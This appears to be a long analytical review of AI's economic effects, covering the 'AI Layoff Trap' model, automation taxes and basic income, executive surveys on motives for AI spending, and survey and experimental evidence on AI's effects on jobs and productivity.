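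Falling prices could also limit the damage. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argued that demand-spiral stories leave out how prices fall when supply rises, which leads people to buy more. Prices do fall in *The AI Layoff Trap*, but each firm's output is fixed, so lower prices can't increase the amount sold or the number of workers needed. Lower prices still benefit customers. At 65% automation, the 0.228 per position that a firm loses in sales is money its customers no longer pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure the damage in wages and profits, so part of what they count as waste is a gain to customers. They acknowledge this omission when they discuss more productive AI. Workers as a group still lose in their model, because some demand comes from outside the sector and so the price falls proportionally less than workers' income.

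Falling wages don't remove the problem either. As layoffs push wages down, replacing people saves less, so firms automate less. But each firm still bears only a fraction of the lost demand it causes. Wages could fall so far that automation stopped being worthwhile, but workers would then earn little more than the AI costs.

### New jobs and monetary policy

*η*, the share of lost wages that workers recover, is the assumption most likely to reverse the result. If laid-off workers soon earn as much as before (*η* = 1), no demand is lost and firms automate 70% of tasks, which is also the joint optimum. If they move to jobs paying 20% more, the joint optimum rises to 80%, but firms automate only 71%. Firms then lay off too few workers, because each ignores most of the benefit its layoffs bring to other companies.

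Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider *η* below 1 more realistic, because past studies found that workers who lost their jobs had large, lasting drops in earnings. Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap"*, a June press release, adds that AI may learn newly created jobs faster than laid-off workers can move into them. The drops in earnings are well documented for past layoffs, but the claim about AI learning new jobs faster is a forecast with little evidence so far.

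Monetary policy could also replace the missing demand. If a central bank cuts interest rates whenever layoffs reduce spending, and keeps total spending steady, one firm's layoffs no longer reduce other firms' sales. In the model, *ℓ* is then effectively zero and the gap disappears. This is hard to achieve because rate cuts take many months to work, rates can't go far below zero, and cuts can't target a town whose main employers have all cut staff at once. A central bank is more likely to offset a gradual national decline in demand than a sudden local one.

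### When other firms' layoffs make layoffs pay

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) examines the local case, in which service firms such as law offices and design studios share a regional market. All the firms already use AI, and each decides whether to keep a full team of specialists working with it or let it take over much of the team's work. Salaries are a fixed cost, while AI fees rise with each client project. A full team makes the service more valuable to clients, so the firm keeps more of every dollar of sales after paying for AI.

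Suppose a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each sales dollar and has a payroll of $10 million, while an automated firm keeps 60 cents and has a payroll of $4 million. The team is worth keeping if the firm's sales exceed $30 million. If every firm keeps its team, local wages support sales of $32 million each. If every firm automates, sales fall to $28 million. Profits are then as follows:

| | Sales of $32 million (all others keep teams) | Sales of $28 million (all others automate) |
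|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its team | $15.6 million | $12.4 million |
| The firm automates | $15.2 million | $12.8 million |

Unlike in *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm's best choice here depends on what other firms do. The outcome is stable if all firms keep their teams or if all automate, but every firm earns more when all keep their teams. Banerjee and Wang show that when firms reorganize at different times, expectations can determine which outcome occurs. From the same starting point, firms rebuild their teams if they expect local demand to grow and automate if they expect it to shrink. Worry about other firms' layoffs can therefore cause layoffs, and the worry turns out to be justified. This isn't FOMO in the strict sense, because each firm has estimated the return.

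Local ownership doesn't necessarily help, because even though profits stay in the region, automated firms send a larger share of each sales dollar to an AI supplier elsewhere. The two models also lead to different policies. If automating is always a firm's best choice, only a lasting tax or subsidy can keep firms from automating. If both outcomes are stable, a payment from automated firms to those that keep teams can restore the better outcome, and the payment can end once the teams are back.

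### Taxing automation and paying a basic income

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. The right rate per automated task is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.30 in the seven-firm example. The tax reduces the saving on each further task, so the firm stops automating at 0.7 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 35%, the joint optimum.

A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work, doesn't change how much firms automate in this model. Suppose it raises each firm's sales by 0.2 per position. The firm earns 0.2 more whether it automates 35% of its tasks or 65%, so 65% is still better. A profit tax doesn't change the choice either. If the government takes a quarter of profits at every automation rate, the most profitable rate before tax is still the most profitable after tax.

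Other policies would close only part of the gap. Retraining that raised *η* from 0.3 to 0.65 would halve it. Giving workers all the profits would narrow it only from 30 points to 26, since workers also spend just half their income in the sector. An agreement among four of the seven firms would bring those four down to 50%, but each would gain by breaking it.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objected in Forward Future's *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs* that the result follows from how Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas define basic income. They treat it as a constant, so it cannot influence any choice. Santens argues that a guaranteed income would let laid-off workers retrain, wait for a better job or start a business, all of which would raise *η* and shrink the gap. He also opposes slowing automation and would rather tax its proceeds to fund a dividend for everyone.

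Santens is right that the result is narrow. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against applying it to every design, and they also call basic income a complement to the tax. But Santens's claim about *η* needs evidence that people who receive a basic income recover more of their lost earnings. The research he cites on Alaska's annual dividend found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work. That suggests the payments don't discourage work much, but it doesn't show that they help laid-off workers find better-paid jobs. Waiting for a good offer could also lower their income for a while.

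The automation tax also has practical problems. A reader of Tax Research UK's *AI automation will not be our salvation* (2026) doubted that anyone could calculate a tax on the people a company has not employed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and mandatory reports, but a token bill looks the same whether the AI replaced a clerk or helped one. They add that a rough tax is better than none. In the example, half the ideal rate would indeed remove three quarters of the lost joint profit, provided the government returned the revenue to firms. Without that refund, even the ideal tax would leave firms worse off than no tax.

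The greater danger is a tax based on the wrong estimate of lost demand. If workers spend 2% of their income in the sector and the government sets the tax as though they spent 50%, firms automate about 40% of tasks when the joint optimum is 69%. That shortfall of about 29 points is far larger than the gap of about one point the tax was supposed to close. A tax in one country could also push automation abroad, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give as a reason for international coordination.

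### Testing the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs in fragmented industries that use capable AI, starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies. In their view, this pattern would be hard to explain with ordinary competitive models, because technology that cuts costs should raise profits. But recessions and AI that costs more than it saves also produce falling profits and layoffs together.

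A better test would look at companies that had no part in the layoffs. Researchers could compare towns where large employers cut jobs because of AI with similar towns without such cuts, and check whether restaurants, shops and other local businesses lost sales. Payroll or tax records could show what share of their former earnings the laid-off workers recovered (*η*), and card payments could show where they cut their spending. Data on owners and AI suppliers would show how much of the saving came back as demand. Boston University describes Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's result as "a mechanism, not a verdict", and the two researchers acknowledge that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to be easy to detect.

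Researchers could also separate this explanation from fear of rivals by observing how companies respond to news. In the basic model, a firm that learns its competitors have automated more than expected changes its profit forecast but not its own plans. In the European experiment by Baumann and colleagues, however, companies raised their planned AI investment when they learned that more of their peers were investing. That counts against the simplest version of the trap, but not against the model by Banerjee and Wang, in which automation by other firms can make automating the better choice. The experiment covered investment plans, not layoffs. Researchers could also look at what happens after the cuts, since a company caught in the trap should get the savings it estimated from AI, while one that acted from FOMO might have to rehire.

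## Surveys of motive: what executives say drives their AI spending

The best-known surveys of why executives invest in AI come from companies that sell AI or advice on it. IBM (2025), which sells both, ran its survey with the research firm Oxford Economics. Dataiku, which sells AI software to businesses, had the polling company Harris Poll ask chief executives about their job security for its *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025) and again a year later. BCG, which advises companies on AI, also touched on job security in its 2026 survey.

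| Survey | Sample | What chief executives agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, February–April 2025 | 2,000 in 33 countries and 24 industries | The risk of falling behind makes them invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value | 64% |
| Same survey | Same | In adopting technology, being fast and wrong is better than being right and slow | 37% |
| Dataiku, published March 2025 | Over 500 in the US, UK, France and Germany | They could lose their job within two years if they don't deliver measurable business gains from AI | 74% |
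| Dataiku, published May 2026 | 900 worldwide | AI failures could cost them their job by the end of 2026 | 78% |
| BCG, 2026 | 640 | Their job depends on getting AI right | 50% |

### Investing before the value is clear

IBM's 64% comes closest to measuring FOMO, because the statement combines fear of rivals with the lack of a clear return. But in IBM's published wording, the risk of falling behind leads chief executives to invest in "some technologies", which need not include AI. The statement also doesn't specify an amount, so a chief executive who once paid for a small trial could agree with it as truthfully as one who had staked the company on AI. The 64% therefore doesn't measure the share of AI spending that fear explains, or even the share of companies whose AI spending it explains.

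Agreement varied little between the countries for which IBM gave separate figures. It was 62% in the UK and Ireland and 69% in India. In the UK and Ireland, 66% also felt they had to take more risks than their rivals to stay ahead.

Other answers in the same survey suggest more discipline. According to IBM, 65% of chief executives said their organization was choosing AI uses by return on investment, and 68% said it had clear ways to measure the return on innovation. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% must have said both that fear makes them invest early and that they choose AI uses by their return. A company can do both if it estimates the return on some technologies and buys others without an estimate. But the overlap means that many of the 64% who said fear makes them invest early do estimate returns at least some of the time.

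A later IBM survey gives better evidence that companies lack estimates of their return on AI. *IBM Study* (2026) reported in January that 79% of executives expected AI to contribute significantly to their revenue by 2030, but only 24% had a clear view of where that revenue would come from. They still expected AI investment to grow by about 150% over the same period. These questions were about AI itself, and the answers suggest that many companies are investing for a return they can't yet describe. But the questions didn't mention rivals, so either optimism or fear could explain the answers.

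Optimism does seem to have been widespread. IBM (2026) surveyed another 2,000 chief executives and senior leaders between February and April 2026. Business Today (2026) reported that only 10% said advanced AI was mainly driving growth, although two years earlier 49% had expected generative AI to be their main source of growth by 2026. An executive who expected that growth had a reason to spend heavily even if no competitor had bought anything.

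### How the wording shapes the answer

Agreeing with a statement is much easier than naming a motive unprompted. People tend to agree with survey statements, especially ones that sound reasonable and commit them to nothing. A chief executive who never thought about rivals when approving an AI budget might still agree that the risk of falling behind played a part. The survey's sponsor also chooses the statements and decides which results to headline, and AI vendors benefit when executives read that their peers are in a hurry.

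A survey can also understate the fear of falling behind by leaving it off the list of reasons. In the European survey that Baumann and colleagues used for their experiment, companies using AI picked their two main reasons from a fixed list. Improving core processes came first with 28%, followed by improving other processes (25%), supporting research and innovation (14%), reducing staff costs (12%) and expanding the product range (9%). The list had no option about competitors. IBM did offer respondents the fear of falling behind, and most of them accepted it. Neither survey shows how many executives would have raised it themselves.

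An open question, such as "Why did you raise your AI budget this year?", would avoid this problem. But executives may be reluctant to admit that they copied a rival, or may not realize that they did. Researchers can get around the reluctance with a list experiment. Half the executives see four ordinary reasons for buying AI, and the other half see the same four plus "our competitors were buying it". Each executive reports only how many reasons apply, so none has to admit individually to the extra one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of executives bought AI at least partly because their competitors did.

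Executives who sincerely say that fear drives their AI spending may still be making a good decision, since their companies may really stand to lose customers to rivals. The spending can also be worthwhile when most projects disappoint. In IBM's 2025 survey, chief executives reported that only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return and 16% had spread across the whole company. But if a company spends $1 million on each of four projects, and three return nothing while the fourth returns $6 million, it is $2 million better off even though three quarters of its projects failed. IBM's figures don't include the sizes of the gains and losses, so they can't show whether the programs were worthwhile overall.

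### Fear for their own jobs

Chief executives also have personal reasons to invest. Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, told Fortune (2025) that many of them were almost fearful of losing their position "because of not doing enough" about AI. Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026) instead described a fear of being held accountable for AI's results. In that survey, 87% of chief executives said they would stake their job on delivering those results.

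The rise from 74% to 78% between the two surveys is weak evidence that fear is growing. The first survey's question covered the next two years, while the second's covered the period to the end of 2026. The second survey also included more countries, and with samples of this size a difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Press reports disagree on the figure, and HRD's *CEOs wary of losing work due to failed AI adoption, report finds* puts it at 80%. BCG's result was much lower. Differences in wording and sampling may explain much of that gap, but together the surveys suggest that a large share of chief executives connect AI with keeping their jobs.

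How this fear affects spending depends on what boards punish. Reputational herding works only if boards forgive executives for failures that other companies share. But Dataiku's 2025 question was about failing to deliver measurable gains, and an executive worried about that has good reason to estimate the return before buying anything. The same worry could also lead executives to favor gains they can measure quickly. Savings on salaries from job cuts appear in the accounts within months, while better customer service may take years to show up in sales.

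In the 2026 survey, 65% of chief executives worried more about committing too early to AI vendors while the market had no clear leader, according to Tech Observer. The other 35% worried more about under-investing while they waited for winners to emerge. This counts against the idea that fear of missing out was the dominant worry by 2026. However, the question was about vendors, and a company can rush to use AI while avoiding a long contract with any one supplier. The two shares add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had to pick one answer, so many of the 65% may have had both fears.

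Boards seem to press for speed and for proof at the same time. Many chief executives told BCG that their board was rushing AI. Fast Company Middle East's *80% of CEOs worry their job is at risk if AI fails* reports that 72% of American chief executives in Dataiku's 2026 survey felt pressure from their board to prove that AI was paying off. An executive under both pressures might buy first and look for a return afterwards, or use the demand for proof to justify a slower start. The percentages don't show which response is more common.

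These surveys provide less evidence about pressure from investors. Ju's findings on exaggerated disclosure suggest that some executives respond to investors more by talking about AI than by buying it.

### How close executives are to the work

Executives can also overspend on AI because they overestimate it, even if they don't fear competitors. Aaron Levie, who runs the content-management company Box, made this argument in a post on X on May 24, 2026. He wrote that chief executives were "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they were too far from the "last mile" of the work (quoted in Fortune, 2026), meaning the steps between an impressive first result and something the business can use. In his view, executives who try AI see the "happy path", where everything goes well, and often overlook the next 10 or 20 things that have to happen.

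it-daily illustrated the argument with a chief executive who asks AI for a contract and gets a clean document. Someone else still has to remove clauses that create legal risk and fit the contract to the company's existing agreements. If the executive asks for a prototype of a program, engineers have to review the code, fix the bugs and find places where it relies on software libraries that don't exist.

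The size of the error depends on how much of the job those later steps take up. Suppose a contract takes 20 hours, including five for drafting. If AI cuts the drafting to half an hour, an executive who sees only the draft sees a saving of 90%, but the saving on the whole contract is 4.5 hours, or 22.5%. If the lawyers then need two extra hours to check the AI's draft, the overall saving falls to 12.5%.

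Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that more than two thirds used AI regularly. Their use averaged 1.5 hours a week. About a quarter of top executives did not use it, according to ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains*. The *Firm Data on AI* survey is more reliable than most online polls of executives because the researchers verified respondents' identities and checked their job titles, as TBPN Digest (2026) pointed out.

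*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) drew on a postal survey of chief executives at German companies in mid-2026. Of the 1,435 companies in the sample, about half were in the information economy and half in manufacturing. Some 67% of respondents used AI daily or several times a week, although 71% of them were at least 50 years old.

These figures weaken the idea that executives know AI only from demonstrations. Altiorem's *Firm data on AI* reports that employees in a separate survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, not much more than executives did. But Levie's argument is mainly about what happens after the AI produces its answer. A chief executive who uses AI every day to summarize reports might never have to correct a contract or fix a program, and a survey that measures only hours of use would not show this.

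A more direct way to test whether distance from the work makes people overrate AI is to compare executives' expectations with those of their staff. According to Altiorem, executives forecast an average productivity rise of 1.4%, and employees forecast 0.9%. The difference is in the direction Levie predicted, but a forecast of 1.4% is hardly delusional. However, Levie was writing about technology executives, who may be much more enthusiastic than the average executive in a four-country sample.

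Personal experience probably influences these expectations. ZEW's *Generative AI Reaches the Board Room*, based on about 1,200 German companies, reported that executives' experience with generative AI affected how optimistic they were about its potential to raise productivity. That fits Levie's premise that executives generalize from what they have tried. Researchers would have to do two things to show that executives generalize badly: compare their forecasts with what AI later achieved in their companies, and check whether those who did more of the detailed work themselves made better forecasts.

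### Experiments that change what companies believe

A survey can record a belief without showing that it affects any decision. Experiments that give companies new information can test that link.

Menkhoff's experiment in Germany separated news about what AI can do from news about who is using it. Menkhoff (2024) registered the design in *Firms' AI Adoption* before the survey began that June, planning for about 2,000 companies in each of three groups. One group received no information. Another read about recent studies finding large productivity gains from generative AI. The third learned how many companies in its own industry had adopted AI, according to the previous year's survey. The rise in optimism that Menkhoff found occurred regardless of companies' prior beliefs, but it did not reduce their uncertainty. The greater adoption a year later therefore came from increased optimism rather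 than greater certainty. Of these experiments, only Menkhoff's measured adoption itself and not just stated plans.

By late 2025, more good news about productivity seems to have had less effect, at least on managers below the executive level. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed each of about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos. One summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI developers. The productivity video had no significant average effect on managers' intentions to adopt AI or recommend it, probably because most were already optimistic. But it made managers with little experience of AI more willing to recommend it.

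Managers who saw the video about lost jobs became much less willing to adopt or recommend AI. About two in three of them scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect. They also planned for fewer staff, although that effect was smaller. They became more cautious about both AI and staffing, rather than planning to replace people with AI. The participants were paid members of an online panel who answered minutes after the video, and many of them supervised small teams. Their answers are weak evidence of why chief executives buy AI, but they suggest that a chief executive in a hurry may meet resistance from the managers who have to put it to use.

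*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) also found that plans to adopt AI can rise without a detectable change in hiring. In an experiment, some German tax advisers were told how much of the work in their field could be automated, which raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, from about 71%. Job advertisements from April to August 2025 showed no detectable change. The estimate rules out a fall of more than 0.2 percentage points in the share of firms advertising a vacancy. Five months may be too short for hiring to respond, but the result suggests that a plan to buy AI is not necessarily a plan to cut jobs.

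Telling companies about their rivals' investment tests FOMO more directly. In the European experiment by Baumann and colleagues, planned AI investment rose on average. Companies that had underestimated their domestic peers' investment raised their plans, while those that had overestimated it tended to lower them. A company that plans to spend less after learning that fewer rivals have bought AI than it thought must have been following those rivals to some extent.

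Respondents probably didn't raise their own figures just to please the interviewer. The interviewer gave them figures for both domestic and foreign companies, and someone eager to please would probably have responded to both, but only beliefs about domestic companies affected respondents' plans.

Fear of dismissal is unlikely to explain most of the response. More than half of the companies had fewer than 15 employees, and about four fifths belonged to families, entrepreneurs or a single owner. In many of them, the person deciding on AI would have had no board that could dismiss them. The sample is less informative about large corporations, which buy far more tokens. Among companies with above-median sales, each one-point rise in the percentage of domestic peers expected to invest raised the planned AI share of investment by 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.84 among smaller companies.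 The estimate for the smaller companies is statistically weak, so the true difference could be much narrower.

Cullen and colleagues found no significant effect on AI plans in their Italian experiment, even among the companies that had underestimated their competitors the most. Two differences in design may explain the contrast with the European study. The Italian companies learned what share of their competitors used robots or AI, but not the share that used AI alone. They also reported whether they would adopt AI by 2027, which about half already intended to do, while the European companies reported how much they would spend. Baumann and colleagues likewise found no significant effect on whether a company planned to invest at all. News about rivals may therefore do more to increase AI budgets than to persuade companies to start investing, though both studies could have missed a modest effect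 on the decision to start.

None of these experiments recorded whether companies had estimated a return before changing their plans, so they can't distinguish fear of missing out from a sound response to competition. A better experiment would tell one group how many rivals had adopted AI, and give another group the same number plus the rivals' poor financial results. A company worried about losing customers, or trying to learn from others, should raise its budget less in the second group, because rivals that gain nothing from AI don't threaten its business or give it a reason to copy them. A company acting from fear of missing out would raise its budget in either group.

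## Surveys of effect: what executives say AI has done to jobs and output

The best surveys of AI's effects on companies come from researchers who work with central banks. Most of the executives they questioned in late 2025 said AI had not changed their company's headcount or sales per employee, although a sizable minority expected changes over the next few years. Other surveys, mostly by consulting and research firms, seem to show large companies already cutting staff because of AI, often before it works. Much of the difference in results comes from which companies took part and what each survey counted as a cut.

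### Small effects so far in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* reports on surveys that put the same questions to executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run the surveys in the first three countries, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. In the US and the UK, staff recruit executives by telephone and do not pay them. Paid online surveys aimed at senior people can attract many impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents in one study the paper cites.

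The researchers asked executives how adopting AI had affected their company's number of employees over the past three years. Executives could answer that it had no effect, or that it had raised or lowered the number by less than 5% or by more than 5%. More than 90% chose no effect. The researchers also asked a parallel question about productivity, which they defined as the volume of sales per employee, and 89% reported no effect.

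| Country | Companies reporting no effect on jobs | Average effect on jobs, past three years | Expected effect on productivity, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 89% | −0.09% | +2.3% |
| UK | 89% | −0.14% | +1.9% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | +0.9% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | +0.9% |
| All four | over 90% | about 0 | +1.4% |

To calculate the averages, the researchers treated every change below 5% as 2.5% and every larger one as 7.5%. The forecast for jobs shows how this works. Over the next three years, 18% of companies expected AI to cause a small fall in employment, 8% expected a large fall, 63% expected no effect and the rest expected growth. The falls contribute

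0.18 × 2.5 + 0.08 × 7.5 = 1.05 percentage points,

and expected growth elsewhere offsets about a third of that, which leaves a net fall of 0.7%. The researchers put this at about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. The result is sensitive to the 7.5% assumption. If the companies expecting a large fall actually went on to cut 15% of their staff, the average would be −1.3%.

The broad categories could also hide small gains. On average, executives reported that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years. But an executive whose company had gained 0.5% might well have chosen "no effect". If every company in that category had gained that much, the real average would be more than twice as high, though still small.

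Executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, so they planned to use roughly half of the productivity gain to sell more and the other half to employ fewer people. Some of the British companies that expected employment to fall answered a follow-up question about how this would happen. They said about two thirds of the fall would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more existing staff leaving. A hiring slowdown is easier to reverse than dismissals and rarely makes the news.

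These executives have forecast their companies' total employment reasonably well. In one of the national panels, companies that forecast 10 percentage points more employment growth than others later grew by about 4.7 points more. Anyone can check such a forecast a year later, but to say how AI has changed employment, an executive must also guess how many people the company would employ without AI.

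About 3,000 American workers, asked the same questions in December 2025, predicted that AI would raise employment at their companies by 0.5% over three years, while American executives predicted a fall of 1.2%. The workers also predicted a smaller rise in productivity, 0.9% compared with the executives' 2.3%. That gap is much wider than the one between the workers' forecast and the four-country average, which gives more support to Levie's argument. But the differences don't show which group is right, and executives know more about future staffing plans.

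### American finance chiefs on 2026

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 senior financial executives in the US in late 2025. Most came from the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The executives reported how AI had changed their companies in 2025 and how they expected it to change them in 2026.

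On average, the executives reported almost no effect on employment in 2025. For 2026, companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7%, while smaller companies expected a rise of about 0.1%. After weighting the answers to match the US economy, Baslandze and colleagues estimated that AI would eliminate about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the total. The 95% confidence interval of 262,000 to 741,000 accounts for sampling error but not for executives misjudging their own plans. Finance and highly skilled services account for about three quarters of the expected losses.

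The two surveys agree closely. The American forecast in *Firm Data on AI*, a fall of 1.2% over three years, works out to 0.4% a year. The Atlanta Fed took part in both projects, which makes the agreement slightly less impressive.

A small change in total employment can hide larger shifts between occupations. When asked which roles AI would replace, half of the finance chiefs said none and 44% named at least one. They mentioned office and administrative support about twice as often for replacement as for improvement. For computer occupations, they mentioned replacement about six times for every ten mentions of improvement. They expected the share of employees in routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, and the share in skilled technical jobs to rise. The expected clerical losses were larger at big companies and the expected technical gains were larger at small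 ones, so a clerk who loses one job may not be able to move into another at the same employer.

The typical company was also spending very little. The median small company expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large one $300,000. Median spending per employee was $357 at small companies and $258 at large ones. More than half of the money went to subscriptions, services and training.

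Other surveys by the same central banks give much higher figures. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reported in May that companies in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026, 74% more than the year before, while manufacturers expected to spend nearly $900. A revised version of *Firm Data on AI* put the figure at about $2,000 for a group of American companies, according to an October summary in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* (Orrell, 2026). These are probably averages, which a few heavy spenders can pull far above the median. For example, if nine of ten equally sized companies spend $300 per employee and the other spends $17,000, the median is $300 and the average is $1,970.

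A company that spends $300 per employee on AI is taking little financial risk, whatever its executives feel about their rivals. If fear of missing out causes large, careless purchases, it must do so at a minority of companies, and a survey of typical companies will reveal little about them.

### Perceived gains and revenue

The CFO Survey measured productivity in two ways. One question asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. Baslandze and colleagues call the answer the perceived gain. They also calculated an implied gain from two other answers, the changes that executives attributed to AI in revenue and in employment. For small changes,

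growth in revenue per employee ≈ growth in revenue − growth in employment.

A company that credits AI with 2% more revenue and 1% fewer staff therefore has an implied gain of about 3%. The average answers give the following results:

| | Revenue | Employment | Implied gain | Perceived gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies, 2025 | +0.54% | −0.01% | 0.55% | 1.67% |
| Large companies, 2025 | +1.04% | −0.01% | 1.05% | 2.10% |
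| Small companies, 2026 (expected) | +1.82% | +0.08% | 1.74% | 2.97% |
| Large companies, 2026 (expected) | +1.83% | −0.70% | 2.53% | 3.06% |

For 2026, Baslandze and colleagues give implied gains of 1.62% and 2.41%, slightly below these simple subtractions. By either calculation, executives thought AI had raised productivity considerably more than their own revenue and staffing figures implied. In 2025, the perceived gain was twice the implied gain at large companies and three times the implied gain at small ones.

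Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is mostly a delay. Staff may finish tasks faster but spend the saved time learning the tools and trying new uses, and better products take time to sell. Economists saw the same pattern with computers, whose benefits appeared in productivity statistics years after companies bought them. In support of this explanation, the perceived gains for 2025 were close to the implied gains for 2026 in every sector. But the 2026 revenue figures were forecasts by the same executives, so the match shows only that they expect revenue to catch up.

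Some of the missing revenue may never arrive, because faster work earns a company nothing unless it uses the saved hours well. Competition can also pass the gain to customers by lowering prices. If output per worker rises by 3% and prices fall by 2%, revenue per worker rises by only about 1%, and customers receive most of the benefit.

Revenue can also overstate AI's benefits when a company takes customers from a rival. Companies that called product development a very important reason for investing in AI had implied gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than companies that didn't, after allowing for sector and other motives. The difference was the same for reaching or serving customers, some of whom presumably came from competitors.

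Companies that put a high priority on cutting labor costs, in contrast, did not have significantly larger gains. This doesn't prove that cutting labor costs fails, because the results are correlations among about 350 companies, and the motives explain little of the variation between them. Cost reduction also mattered somewhat more at large companies. But the results don't support the idea that staff cuts were the main source of gains from AI.

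Neither measure of productivity subtracts the cost of the AI, but this makes little difference for a typical company. If revenue is $200,000 per employee and AI raises it by 1.8%, the extra $3,600 is at least ten times the median spending on AI per employee. Professional and business services, however, expected to spend $3,470 per employee, which is almost as much as that extra revenue, and only part of the revenue is profit.

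Most of these companies rent their AI, so they have bought little new equipment or software. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that additional capital per worker accounts for only about 15% of the implied gain. During the computer boom of the 1990s, it accounted for about half of productivity growth.

A later survey also found larger benefits for individuals than for their companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey between May 4 and June 8, 2026. About 80% of those who used AI at work thought it had made them more productive. Only 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed at all to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes. That share was about the same as in 2025, even though more organizations were using AI widely. About 6% attributed at least 5% of those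 earnings to AI and called its effect significant.

### Job cuts ahead of the technology

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*, described companies reducing headcount because of what they expected AI to do in the near future. Their evidence was a survey of 1,006 top executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*. In their full report, they warned employers against dismissing people or freezing hiring based on abilities AI had not yet demonstrated, saying that doing so created "risk, not efficiency", as quoted in HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*.

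This is the most direct survey evidence of anticipatory layoffs. It conflicts less with *Firm Data on AI* than it first appears to, because that survey asked about the effect of *adopting* AI. An executive who had cut staff before the system arrived could truthfully answer that adoption had no effect. Surveys that ask only about past effects will tend to miss cuts that companies make in advance.

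The prospect of AI is also a convenient justification for cuts that have other causes. Staff and customers can notice whether AI handles a company's calls now, but nobody can yet disprove a claim that it will do so next year. Some of the executives who reported anticipatory cuts may therefore have been describing cuts they would have made anyway. They have less reason to misstate their motives in a confidential questionnaire than in a press release, but people also deceive themselves about why they made a decision, in ways that flatter them.

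Cutting jobs early is one sign of fear of missing out, but these executives may not have been reacting to rivals. A chief executive might cut early because of a promising trial or a general belief that AI will soon do most office work.

In late 2025, the research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion (Angelo, 2026; CIO, 2026). OODA Loop's *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* reports that 80% of the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology had reduced their workforce. The average reduction was between 1% and 15% (CIO, 2026). Companies with high returns on their automation projects had cut staff at about the same rate as companies with modest or negative returns.

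Gartner's finding suggests that many companies cut jobs before AI had proved itself. If they had waited, those with the best results should have cut the most. Another possibility is that successful companies freed up staff time but used it to grow. A company with a good AI system and rising sales might cut nobody, while one with the same system and flat sales might cut 10%.

Job cuts may have improved profits even though companies with large cuts had no better returns than the rest. This could happen if companies cut the most jobs when their AI projects are going badly, to recover the money. Surveys of executives who regret their layoffs give more direct evidence of whether the cuts helped, although these surveys have problems too.

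### Why the results differ so much

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of a US Census Bureau survey sent to hundreds of thousands of businesses. In the round from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said AI had raised their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had lowered it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. These percentages probably cover only businesses that used AI, because the share reporting an effect in the earlier round was about the same as the share of all businesses using AI.

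Morgan Stanley found much larger losses when it surveyed companies in banking, software, computer hardware, semiconductors and professional services. According to Pound Sterling Live, the companies had eliminated 12% of roles over the previous 12 months and had not refilled another 15% after people left. They had also made new hires equal to 22% of roles, so the net loss was 5%.

| Survey | Companies | Period | Result |
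|---|---|---|---|
| *Firm Data on AI* | All industries in four countries | Past three years | Average effect on jobs about zero |
| Baslandze and colleagues | US companies of all sizes | 2026, expected | AI cuts jobs by less than 0.4% |
| Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes | Past six months | 2.0% cut jobs because of AI, 2.3% added them |
| Gartner | Revenue of $1 billion or more, and had tried AI or other automation | After the projects began | 80% had reduced their workforce |
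| Morgan Stanley | Five industries with heavy use of AI | Past 12 months | Net loss of 5% of jobs |

Gartner's 80% is a share of companies, while the 0.4% from Baslandze and colleagues is a share of jobs. If 80% of companies each cut 1% of their staff, 0.8% of jobs disappear, which is close to what large companies in the CFO Survey expected for 2026. But if the average cut was 5%, the loss is 4%, and the two surveys disagree.

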